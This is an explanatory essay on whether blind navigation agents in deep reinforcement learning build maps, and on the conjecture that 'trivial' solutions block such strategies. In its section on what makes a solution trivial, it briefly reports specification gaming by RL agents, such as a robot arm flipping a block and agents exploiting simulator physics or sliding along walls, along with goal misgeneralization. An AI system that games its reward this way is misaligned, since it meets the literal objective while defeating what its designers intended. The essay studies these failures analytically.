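# Why trivial solutions in deep reinforcement learning may keep agents from learning structured strategies such as map-building

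## The conjecture and the navigation task behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Its designers choose the reward, often hoping for a particular kind of behaviour, but training finds the behaviour that earns the reward. For example, designers who reward a simulated robot for reaching places in a house may hope that it will keep track of the rooms it has passed through, but other ways of moving about may earn just as much reward.

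Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained "blind" agents, which sense only their position and heading relative to their start, to find their way through unfamiliar houses. They then trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct a floor plan from the agents' memory, and it succeeded to a fair degree. When they tried the same with a sighted agent, which also receives depth images, they found no convincing evidence of a floor plan. This is puzzling because the sighted agent has all of a blind agent's sensors, so it could in principle work out anything about a building that a blind agent can.

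Their explanation is that for strategies like map-building to emerge, "the learning problem must not admit 'trivial' solutions". A trivial solution earns the training reward without any of the structured strategy the designers hoped for. A structured strategy, which they call "higher-level", relies on an internal model of the task, such as a plan or a map. A map is information in the agent's memory about the layout of a place, good enough to support shorter routes and predictions about space the agent has not visited. On this account, blindness made the problem hard enough to rule out most trivial solutions, and so the agents learned to build maps.

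The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at the machine learning conference ICLR, and the committee praised the rigour of the investigation (Wang, 2023, *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*). That praise fits the experiments on blind agents, but the conjecture about trivial solutions takes up only a few sentences in the paper.

### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step $t$ it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward $r_t$. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, which gives each available action a probability in the light of what the agent has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

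$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wijmans and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward that lies 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its face value.

No term in this sum measures how the agent obtained its reward. If a policy that keeps a map and a policy that follows the walls collect the same total, the training objective does not favor the one with the map.

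The search uses a policy-gradient method. The agent acts, and the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. It then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than predicted more probable. Nearly all the navigation agents discussed here use a variant called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes how PPO keeps each update small by removing any gain from shifting an action's probability too far at once.

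Navigation in an unfamiliar building is also difficult because of partial observability, meaning that the agent's current observation does not determine the state of the world. A blind agent three metres north of its start gets the same reading whether it faces a wall or an open doorway. A reactive policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, must treat the two situations alike. An agent with memory can do better because it may remember bumping into the wall.

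The agent's memory is a set of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. The blind agents carried 3,072 of them. At each step, the network uses these numbers and the new observation to compute the action probabilities and an updated set of numbers. The network's weights, which training adjusts, hold what the agent learned across hundreds of training buildings and stay fixed during a test. The recurrent memory starts afresh each episode and holds only what the agent has gathered since. A map of a house the agent has never entered before can therefore only be in the recurrent memory, which is where Wijmans and colleagues looked for one.

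They also ran an experiment showing that blindness alone did not make the problem hard, and that much of the difficulty came from the building being unfamiliar. They trained blind agents in one building each (three buildings in all) and gave positions in a fixed coordinate system, so an agent could tell where it was in the building from the coordinates alone. These agents learned to take almost the shortest possible paths and never learned the wall-following that the other blind agents relied on, but they failed every time in a new building.

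### PointGoal navigation

The task is PointGoal navigation, in which an agent must reach coordinates given relative to its starting point, in an unfamiliar building and without a floor plan. Walls and furniture make this difficult. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the standard definition in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* and remarked that the task is trivial in an empty environment, where an agent need only face the goal and walk.

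Most of the work runs in Habitat, a simulator that Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) built around 3D scans of real buildings. The agent is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall. It has four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop. An episode counts as a success only if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. Anderson and colleagues had insisted on an explicit stop signal because, without one, an agent that happened to pass the goal would get credit for finding it. A simulator setting called sliding lets an agent that walks into an obstacle make partial progress by gliding along it.

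Savva and colleagues call an episode trivial if an unobstructed straight line joins start and goal. To keep the task from being too easy, they removed many episodes that were close to trivial. This reduced the share of nearly straight episodes from 37% to 10% in Gibson, one of their two collections of buildings. A hand-written rule that turns towards the goal and walks forward, which is about as simple as a reactive policy can be, still reached the goal in 23% of the Gibson test episodes and in 12% of those in the larger buildings of the Matterport3D collection. When Wijmans and colleagues tested blind agents in 2023, they used only episodes in which the shortest path was at least 1.1 times the straight-line distance.

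The blind agents' reward had two parts. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Every other action earned

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001 ,$$

where $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal before the action and $d_{t+1}$ its length afterwards. The simulator computes these lengths from the floor plan, which the agent never receives. A forward step straight along the shortest path earns 0.249, and a turn on the spot costs 0.001.

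Without discounting, a detour doesn't change the total progress reward over an episode, because the agent regains on the return whatever it lost on the way out. An agent that reaches a goal 10 m away collects 10 for progress whether it walked 10 m or 16 m, and the 24 extra forward steps add only 0.024 in penalties. Discounting favours speed more strongly, since a delay of 24 steps takes about a fifth off the value of the final 2.5. Even so, a clumsy path that ends at the goal can earn most of what a direct one earns. The agent is rewarded for making progress and arriving, and modestly more for doing so quickly, but not for building a map as such.

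For evaluation researchers use a stricter yardstick, success weighted by path length, or SPL. An episode that ends in failure scores 0. A successful one scores

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,\,p)} ,$$

where $\ell$ stands for the length of the shortest path and $p$ for the distance the agent walked. SPL is the average of these scores over all the test episodes. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m in each of three episodes. The agent walks exactly 10 m in the first, takes 16 m in the second, and never arrives in the third. Its scores are 1, 10/16 = 0.625 and 0, and its SPL is their average, about 0.54.

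(The appendix of the 2023 paper prints "min" where the formula should have "max". With "min" the 16 m path would score 10/10 = 1, detours would cost nothing, and SPL could never fall below the success rate. The paper's own results, a success rate of 95.1% and an SPL of 62.9% for the blind agents, show that this is a misprint.)

SPL combines success rate and path efficiency into one number, though the two matter separately for the question of maps. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds half the time by perfect paths scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. SPL therefore has to be reported alongside the success rate. It also ignores time, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower an agent's score. SPL is harsh in another respect, because it compares the agent's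 path with the shortest one, which only somebody with the floor plan could be sure of finding.

Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar surroundings. A year later, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained sighted agents for up to 2.5 billion steps, and the best scored 0.948 on the test buildings. The agents had no built-in mapping component. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned to exploit regularities in the layouts of real buildings.

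The task is still in use. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a controlled baseline for navigation competence because the goal is simple to specify. Qwen-RobotNav's training data include 984,000 PointGoal samples.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the conjecture contains four claims:

1. Where a trivial solution exists, deep reinforcement learning takes it.
2. Taking a trivial solution keeps structured strategies from emerging.
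3. Minimal perception removes trivial solutions, or at any rate most of them.
4. This is why the blind agents built maps.

Wijmans and colleagues don't separate the claim that deep reinforcement learning favors trivial solutions from the claim that these solutions keep agents from learning structured strategies, but the first could be true without the second. An agent might learn a trivial solution early in training, then refine it by building a map once that solution stops yielding improvement.

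If poor perception removes trivial solutions, it does so in combination with other features of the task. The agents trained in a single building were as blind as the others, but they earned the reward by following routes they had learned in advance, with no need to work out a layout on the spot. Changing the building from episode to episode ruled out that strategy.

A rival explanation of the blind agents' maps leaves the other three claims unaffected. A blind agent that has found a wall by bumping into it must remember the wall or bump into it again, whereas a sighted agent can look. Perhaps the sighted agent has no detailed map because a map would add little to what its camera supplies. Wijmans and colleagues allow that rich perception may fill in details "in the moment". The conjecture's second premise is stronger, since it holds that the easy solution hinders the agent from learning the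 harder one. The two explanations predict different results in a task where a map would help a sighted agent earn more reward. If the agent lacked a map only because it had no use for one, it should now learn to build one. If trivial solutions hinder learning, it may fail to do so for as long as some easier behaviour still earns a good part of the reward.

The phrase "must not admit" also makes the absence of trivial solutions necessary but not sufficient, since an agent may simply fail at a hard problem that has none. The conjecture is still a strong claim. Taken strictly, a single agent that built a map when a trivial solution was available would refute it.

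Wijmans and colleagues offered all this as a conjecture (they write "we believe" about the part on perception) and did not test it. They also never name the trivial solution that their sighted agent is supposed to have found. They had removed the agents' senses for a different reason, to exclude landmarks, smells and other cues that might explain successful navigation without a map. Instead of training a sighted agent to match the blind ones, they used an already trained agent from the 2019 work of Wijmans and colleagues. It differed from the blind agents in its network, its training buildings and its reward, where the bonus for stopping at the goal grew with SPL. Any of these differences might affect what ends up in memory. A direct test would hold them fixed, vary only what the agent can sense, and say beforehand which trivial solution each sensor makes available.

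## What counts as a map, and the evidence that blind agents build one

The conjecture about trivial solutions is meant to explain why blind agents build maps, so it matters whether they do. The answer depends partly on what "map" means. Wijmans and colleagues count a memory as a map if it supports behaviour such as taking a shorter route, but researchers who study animals have often set a higher standard.

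### Maps in animals and in agents

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat in a maze builds something like a map and uses it to choose a path, rather than learning only links between stimuli and movements. He distinguished a narrow "strip-map", which connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path, from a comprehensive map, which covers enough of the surroundings for the animal to find a new route when its starting point changes. Psychologists and philosophers usually credit Tolman with an early theory of mental representation, but *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that this reading badly distorts the text.

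Tolman's best-known evidence came from the "sunburst" maze. Rats first learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and offered a fan of new ones, and the most popular choice led almost straight to where the food had been. But according to the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, only about 17% of the available studies found a significant preference for the direct path. The original maze also had a bright lamp behind the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light.

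Even a genuine shortcut does not require a map. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes ants that walked directly between two familiar feeding places, along a line they had never walked before, in channels that hid every landmark. The paper attributes this to path integration, which means adding up one's own movements to keep track of distance and direction. An ant that has done this for both feeding places can work out the line between them without knowing anything about the ground it crosses. *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* therefore counts a new route as evidence of a map only if simple path integration cannot explain it. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* is less strict. It reports similar behaviour in mice that had only their own movements to go by, and takes this as proof of a map in Tolman's sense.

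John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel used a stricter definition in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. In a summary of the book, they describe a cognitive map as a set of places connected by distances and directions (O'Keefe and Nadel, 1979). An animal can use it to locate itself and other things, and to get from one place to another "by any available route". They contrast this with route strategies, such as heading for a light or turning right at a corner, which work only while the necessary cue is present. They also tie the map to the hippocampus, a brain region where some neurons are active only when the animal is in a certain place.

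In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not meet this definition. As they read it, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting from. A blind agent receives its position at every step, so it never has to work out where it is. They also do not claim that its network contains anything like the place-sensitive neurons of the hippocampus. This barely weakens the conjecture, because a map in the weaker sense would still be a structured strategy.

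The ants raise a more serious difficulty. A blind agent's inputs include its own position and the goal's, so, much like the ants, it always has the distance and direction of the goal and can walk straight at it without a map. The inputs don't include the positions of the walls and doorways, and a shorter route is evidence of a map only if it depends on information about these. To show that it does, an experiment has to compare agents that have the same sense of position but different memories.

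### Performance in unfamiliar buildings

The blind agents' network is a long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory, adds and discards. Each of its three layers carries two lists of 512 numbers from step to step, which together make up the 3,072 numbers of its recurrent memory, and no part of the network is laid out like a floor plan. The network receives the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and heading, its previous action, and a reading of the distance to the goal that varies only within the last half metre. Wijmans and colleagues added this reading because agents did not learn to stop reliably without it. The sensors and movements are free of noise.

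The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 411 buildings from Gibson and 72 from Matterport3D. They succeeded in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes, with an SPL of 62.9 out of 100. The tests used 18 other Matterport3D buildings, with goals 1.2 to 30 m away and a limit of 2,000 steps. Erik Wijmans recalled in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023) that he first suspected a mistake in the experimental design.

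The agents spent most of each episode close to a wall. To test whether wall-following alone could explain their success, Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written rule from the 1980s. The Bug heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall round to the other side. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall, so the researchers gave it an oracle that always chose the better direction. With this help the Bug always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46.

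The blind agents thus took considerably shorter paths than a wall-follower with inside information. This rules out simple wall-following as the explanation for their performance, but it isn't evidence of a map. An agent trained in 483 buildings could have learned general habits, such as how far to follow a wall before trying for the goal again, and these would be stored in its weights, not in its recurrent memory.

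### How far back the memory reaches

The agents depend on that memory. Wijmans and colleagues tested this by emptying the memory before each action and rebuilding it from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agent had only its current observation, which made it a reactive policy, and it almost never reached the goal. Performance rose with $k$ and levelled off only at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. The agents covered 89 m on average in that many steps.

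These figures are less exact than they look, because the agents had trained with an unlimited memory and were then tested with a limited one. The near-total failure at $k = 1$ probably makes reactive policies look worse than they are, since even the hand-written rule of Savva and colleagues reached some of its goals, though perhaps in easier episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with a limited memory from the start. For a given length of memory, these did better than agents whose memory was limited only after training. But even agents with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, did worse than those with an unlimited memory.

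An agent could use a long memory to keep a list of dead ends rather than a map. A map needs information about where the obstacles are, and a blind agent can get this only by bumping into them. It has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision if it tried to move forward and its position changed by less than it should have.

To see whether the agents make this inference, Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple decoder to judge from the memory whether the last action had ended in a collision. It was right 98% of the time in new buildings. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, but if collisions are less common than other outcomes, a decoder that always answered "no collision" would also beat 50%. Stronger evidence is that the decoder still reached 96% using only ten of the 3,072 numbers. When the researchers plotted these ten numbers for many moments, the points fell into four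 clusters, one for collisions, one for forward steps without a collision and two for turns. So the network seems to have developed a compact collision detector. Together with the position readings, this gives it information from which it could build a map, namely a series of points where there must be an obstacle.

### The memory transplant

To test whether the agents assemble this material into a layout, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment on chimpanzees. In 1973 the psychologist Emil Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around an enclosure and shown where food lay hidden. Once free, the animal did not retrace the path along which it had travelled but collected the food by shorter routes. The version for blind agents works as follows:

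1. A trained agent travels from a start S to a goal T in a building that it has never entered before. The researchers save the contents of its recurrent memory at the moment of arrival.
2. They place a second blind agent at S. It would normally begin with an empty memory, but they give it the saved one.
3. The second agent travels from S to T, using the same sensors and the same coordinate system as the first.

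The second agent has the same kind of network as the first but its own weights. It trained in the same buildings for the same reward, and it began its training episodes with memories taken from the first agent, so it could learn to use them. The first agent was not rewarded for the second's success, so training cannot have shaped its memory to help a successor. The test buildings were new to both agents, so any information the second agent had about a particular building at the start must have come from the transplanted memory.

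The second agent scored an SPL of 85.0, against 62.9 for the first, and rarely followed walls. A sighted agent with a depth camera, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on a larger collection of buildings, scored 83.0 on its first visit.

The step from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates what the memory contributed. The second agent ran only in episodes that the first had completed, about 95% of them. Excluding the first agent's failures, which score 0, would raise its SPL to 62.9/0.951, or about 66. Wijmans and colleagues also ran two controls that allow a fairer comparison. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained, randomly weighted network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The second agent did no better with the untrained network's memory than with an empty one. With the trained agent's memory, it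 scored 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success rate than in either control.

A gain of 13 points is still large, and the explanation given for ants cannot account for it, because the control agents had the same position readings and the same goal. The untrained network's memory failed even though the network had passed through the same places. This shows that feeding a path through a recurrent network is not enough to produce a useful record of a building, and that the first agent had learned to make one.

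When Wijmans and colleagues placed the second agent at T and sent it to S, it did as well as on the outward trip, within the margin of error. The record therefore isn't a list of movements, which would be of little use for the way back. But it could be a trail of positions, which can guide a traveller in both directions and would not count as a map. The crucial question is whether the second agent can improve on the trail.

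It does so mainly by leaving out detours. Wijmans and colleagues went through 216 episodes by hand and marked every stretch where the first agent went out and came back in a rough loop. They found at least one loop in 62% of the episodes, and the average loop took 101 steps and covered 8.23 m. To measure how much of this the second agent cut out, they averaged the walking distance from each point on the first path to the nearest point on the second, then did the same from the second path to the first. A loop that only the first agent walked raises the first average but not the second, so the difference between them shows how much the second agent left out.

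| Memory at the start | Detours removed, S to T | Detours removed, T to S |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained network | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| From the trained agent | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

The transplanted memory more than doubled the figure in both directions.

The second agent also crossed parts of the floor that the first had not. In episodes where the first agent had taken a worse path than average, the second agent's distance from the nearest point on that path averaged 0.32 m on the outward trip and 0.55 m on the return. In a typical case, the first agent had followed two sides of a room and the second cut across. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory contains inferences about which unvisited parts of a building are free to walk through. That would make it much more like a map than a trail, but the evidence is weaker than for the detours. The average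 distances are small, about one or two forward steps. More importantly, the researchers don't give the same figures for the control agents, which would also have left the first agent's path whenever they went another way.

To test how useful the memory was by itself, Wijmans and colleagues switched off the second agent's position and heading readings, so it had to keep track of its own movements, including any collisions. The agent needed some extra reward during training for facing the right way. With the transplanted memory, it could often complete trips of up to 5 m. Returning to S was easier than repeating the trip to T, because the agent could make progress just by turning round and walking. The memory therefore holds enough information to navigate by dead reckoning, at least over short distances.

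All these tests used the same two places. Wijmans and colleagues never sent a second agent to a third place that the first had passed, or started one to the side of the first agent's path. Such trips would distinguish Tolman's comprehensive map from a strip-map, and O'Keefe and Nadel's "any available route" from an improved version of one route. The results so far fit a strip-map that works in both directions, leaves out the detours, and perhaps includes some information about the space on either side.

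### Reading a floor plan out of the memory

Researchers can also examine what the memory contains by using a decoder, called a probe or probing classifier elsewhere in machine learning. They freeze a trained network and record its internal state in many situations, along with a fact about each one, such as the floor plan of the building. A separate network, the decoder, then learns to predict the fact from the internal state. If it succeeds on new examples, the internal state carries information about that fact. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how decoders work and where they mislead.

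It can be hard to tell how much of the success is due to the decoder. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a check in which the decoder also has to learn randomly assigned labels. The internal state contains no information about these labels, so any accuracy on them comes from the decoder's own capacity to memorize. In the studies that Belinkov reviews, simple linear decoders tend to pass this check, while more complex ones often do well on random labels too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a decoder's failure is also poor evidence that the information is absent. This matters for interpreting the sighted agents, where the same decoding gave mixed results.

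The collision decoder was linear, but the floor-plan decoder was much more complex. It passed the first agent's final memory through several layers of processing to produce a 96 by 96 grid, with each cell marked as free or not free. Wijmans and colleagues had it make predictions only within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited. They trained the decoder on episodes from the training buildings and tested it on 5,000 episodes in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder. It therefore could not succeed by memorizing floor plans, and memorization was the main concern behind the random labels.

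They scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. For example, if a plan has 120 free cells and the decoder marks 100 cells as free, 60 of them correctly, the two regions share 60 cells and together cover 160, so the score is 37.5%. The actual average was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. The predictions are rough, and a few are badly wrong, but training clearly makes the floor plan easier to recover.

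The decoder's predictions still depend partly on what it has learned about houses. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder would often predict a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. A blind agent that never touched the second wall has no direct evidence of it, so the prediction must rely on what corridors are usually like, which either the agent's network or the decoder could have learned from the training buildings. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory is "necessary but not sufficient" for predictions about unvisited places.

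The comparison with an untrained network is meant to control for this, since a decoder that reads an untrained network's memory can learn just as much about what houses are like. Belinkov describes such baselines as a way of putting decoding results into perspective, because even random networks retain a good deal of information about their inputs. But an untrained network may record the agent's path so poorly that the decoder cannot tell where the agent has been. The trained agent's advantage might then come from a good record of the path, with the decoder filling in the walls. A decoder given the exact path but not the memory would show how accurate a floor plan can be when it is based only on the path and a general knowledge of houses. If a decoder reading the memory produced a better plan, the memory would have to contain some information about the walls themselves. Wijmans and colleagues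 report no such comparison.

The decoded floor plans are thus weaker evidence of a map than the transplant. They show that the memory contains spatial information in a form that can be turned into a layout, and that agents acquire this form of memory through training, but the decoder might supply much of the layout.

### Forgotten detours

A third set of decoders recovered the agent's past positions, up to 256 steps back. For positions 100 steps in the past, these decoders were off by 1.0 m on average, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received a memory from some other path. Positions on a detour were harder to recover than those on the rest of the path, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal.

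This makes sense for an agent with limited memory and a single destination, but it complicates the interpretation of the transplant. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement arises because the detours are missing from the memory the second agent received. On that account, the first agent has already shortened the route by retaining some parts of its path better than others. The second agent can follow what is left, without having to work out from a layout that a side trip leads nowhere and plan a way past it.

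Selective forgetting is compatible with having a map, since any useful map leaves things out. To identify and drop a detour, an agent must recognize that it has come back to roughly where it was. The position readings make that fairly easy, because the agent could compare its present coordinates with earlier ones and discard everything between two visits to the same place, without any information about walls. The removal of detours is the best-documented part of the transplant's effect, and also the part that a trimmed trail could most easily explain. A trimmed trail would be a weaker explanation for cutting across a room that the first agent had only walked around, which is why the missing control figures matter.

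Decoders can also predict an agent's position a few steps ahead, and they do better than chance at 10 steps. Further ahead, they make large errors whenever the agent is about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues consider this natural, because an agent that could tell a passage was a dead end would not have entered it. Any map an agent has extends only slightly beyond the places it has already explored.

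### From "decodable" to "used"

Even a perfect floor plan in an agent's memory would not prove that the agent uses it to navigate. Belinkov cites experiments in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained language-processing networks on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet decoders could still learn to read it out of the networks. Such information may be left over from earlier stages of processing. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), decoders in general detect information whether or not it is used, a problem that interventions can sometimes remedy.

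*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes two such interventions. Researchers can delete the decoded information from a network's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes, or swap the information between two situations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. For a blind agent, one could alter the part of its memory that represents a doorway so that it represents a solid wall, and see whether the agent looks for another way round. Wijmans and colleagues did not attempt such a precise change, which would require knowing where the memory represents the doorway.

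The transplant is a coarser intervention of the same type. It replaces the entire memory, which changes the second agent's behaviour. This shows more than any decoder could, because the information improves navigation in an unfamiliar building as well as permitting an accurate floor plan. But the agent that navigates better is not the one that made the memory. The second agent was trained separately and could learn to read the first agent's memories during that training, so it is also a kind of decoder, one that produces movements instead of floor plans. It might exploit information that the first agent stored but never used.

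A later experiment comes closer to removing this objection, because the same network writes the memory and reads it. The agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) travelled through random mazes of 10 by 10 cells and kept their recurrent memory after reaching the goal, so they began the next trip through the same maze with their memory of it. Their first trips were often roundabout, but they soon settled on nearly optimal paths, including new and shorter routes around obstacles. However, these agents could benefit from earlier trips during training, which gave them a reason to remember the maze. The blind agents had no such reason, because their episodes ended at the goal and they had no further use for a map of the way there.

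There are nonetheless good reasons to think that the blind agents use what they store. Cutting their memory down to a few hundred steps makes them worse at reaching the goal, so they must use some old information. The memory also becomes useful only through training, since an untrained network's memory doesn't help the second agent. Because that training rewarded the first agent only for its own progress, it probably keeps track of where it has been and where it ran into things because this helped it get out of dead ends. It remains uncertain whether the old information that the first agent relies on is the same information that gives the second agent its shorter routes. Wijmans and colleagues concede that they "do not provide a complete mechanistic account" of how the agents learn to build their maps or of what else the memory contains. The only part of the mechanism they have located is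 the ten numbers that register collisions.

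## What makes a solution trivial

Wijmans and colleagues put the word "trivial" in quotation marks and never define it. They point instead to earlier work on agents that surf on boxes in a game of hide-and-seek, simulated creatures that evolved to take advantage of faulty physics, and navigation agents that slide along walls. All of these earned high scores in ways that their designers had not intended. But a solution can also be trivial without any such trick, and the word covers at least three things:

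- An exploit relies on a flaw in the simulator or the reward.
- A brittle solution works under the training conditions and fails outside them.
- A cheap solution needs little memory or computation.

A solution can be trivial in all of these ways at once, but they are worth separating because showing that agents find exploits doesn't prove that they settle for simple solutions.

### Exploits

When an agent uses an exploit, researchers usually call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues also count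 exploiting simulator flaws as specification gaming, since they regard the training environment as part of the task's specification.

This definition of specification gaming depends on the outcome. An agent that reaches its goal without a map has done what its designers asked, so it is not gaming the specification, even if they hoped it would build one.

The reward in PointGoal navigation is hard to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues warn that an agent may collect shaping rewards, which it receives for steps on the way to a goal, instead of finishing the task. The reward for progress is a shaping reward, but an agent gains almost none of it by walking in circles, because it loses the reward for approaching the goal when it moves away again. An exploit in this task would more likely involve the simulator, as sliding does.

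Some exploits are not simple, so the word "trivial" fits them poorly. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. They place unwanted tricks on the same spectrum as welcome surprises like Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They acknowledge that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

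### Brittle solutions

Much of the literature on machine learning calls brittle solutions shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their locations rather than their appearance.

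Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, give a formal version. Let $L$ be a network's average error, $\theta_s$ the weights of the shortcut, and $\theta^*$ the weights of the intended solution. Then

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta_s)\approx L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{new}}(\theta_s)\gg L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*),$$

where "train" and "new" stand for the training conditions and for changed ones. For a reinforcement learning agent, high reward takes the place of low error. Neither condition involves memory or computation, so a brittle solution could be very demanding. It can also be very cheap. Wen and colleagues describe driving networks that learned from human drivers to repeat their own last action, since drivers seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. A car controlled in this way may stop at a red light and never start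 again.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind, whereas a network that has learned a shortcut fails only when the examples differ systematically from those in training. They say that what counts as the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

An experiment by Wijmans and colleagues is a good test of these definitions. They trained blind agents, each in a single building with coordinates fixed to that building. The agents reached the goal every time during training, with an average SPL of 99 out of 100, but always failed in new buildings.

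Both the single building and the fixed coordinates were needed to make the problem this easy. If the coordinates had been relative to the start, the same reading could have come from many places in the building, and if there had been many buildings, it could have come from any of them. With both, the agent's position, heading and goal determine the best action, so a reactive policy is enough. Wijmans and colleagues describe this as the difference between a partially observable and a fully observable problem.

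The solution is brittle, and the agents' blindness did not prevent it. It is simple in one respect, because it needs no recurrent memory, but the network's weights must store a great deal about one building. Whether it is a shortcut or overfitting depends on how one defines the training conditions. The agent overfitted if it was supposed to learn about houses in general, since it saw only one. But if the goal was to learn that particular house, the fair test is new trips within it, which the agent would presumably pass. For a cleaning robot that never leaves home, memorizing the routes might even be the intended solution.

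The agents trained in a single building failed completely in new ones. The hand-written rule of Savva and colleagues, which turns towards the goal and walks, sometimes succeeded, so the agents seem not to have learned even that habit in a form that carried over. This fits a remark by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that agents whose training lacks variety tend to memorize simple sequences of actions.

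Langosco and colleagues were mainly interested in another kind of failure, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasize in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even if the reward is exactly right. This distinguishes it from specification gaming. The single-building agents are not an example of goal misgeneralization, because they lost the ability to get around when they were put in a new building.

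The coin agents also show that a brittle solution can coexist with real skill. Going right was easier to learn than looking for the coin, but it replaced only that part of the task. The agents still had to learn about enemies and obstacles because nothing in the training levels let them avoid doing so.

Brittle solutions remain common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, including simplified ones, and found that their scores fell on most of them. One type of agent, IMPALA, still scored above the human level on average, so brittleness comes in degrees. Brittleness also depends on how reliable the misleading cue is. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to use software tools and found that they could learn to choose a tool from superficial cues in the prompt, without working out whether the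 task required it. This habit largely disappeared when the cue and the tool went together less than about 80% of the time. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels.

### Cheap solutions

A sighted agent could head for its goal and steer around whatever it sees in the way. This strategy is trivial only in that it needs no map and hardly any memory. It relies on no flaw in the simulator, and it works in houses the agent has never entered. It isn't a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term.

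Only experiments can show how well an agent without memory would do. Its camera doesn't show what lies behind a wall, and it may walk into the same dead end again and again. *Learning with a Mole* (2023) assumes that agents in 3D environments need some form of memory. But even a few seconds of memory may help a lot.

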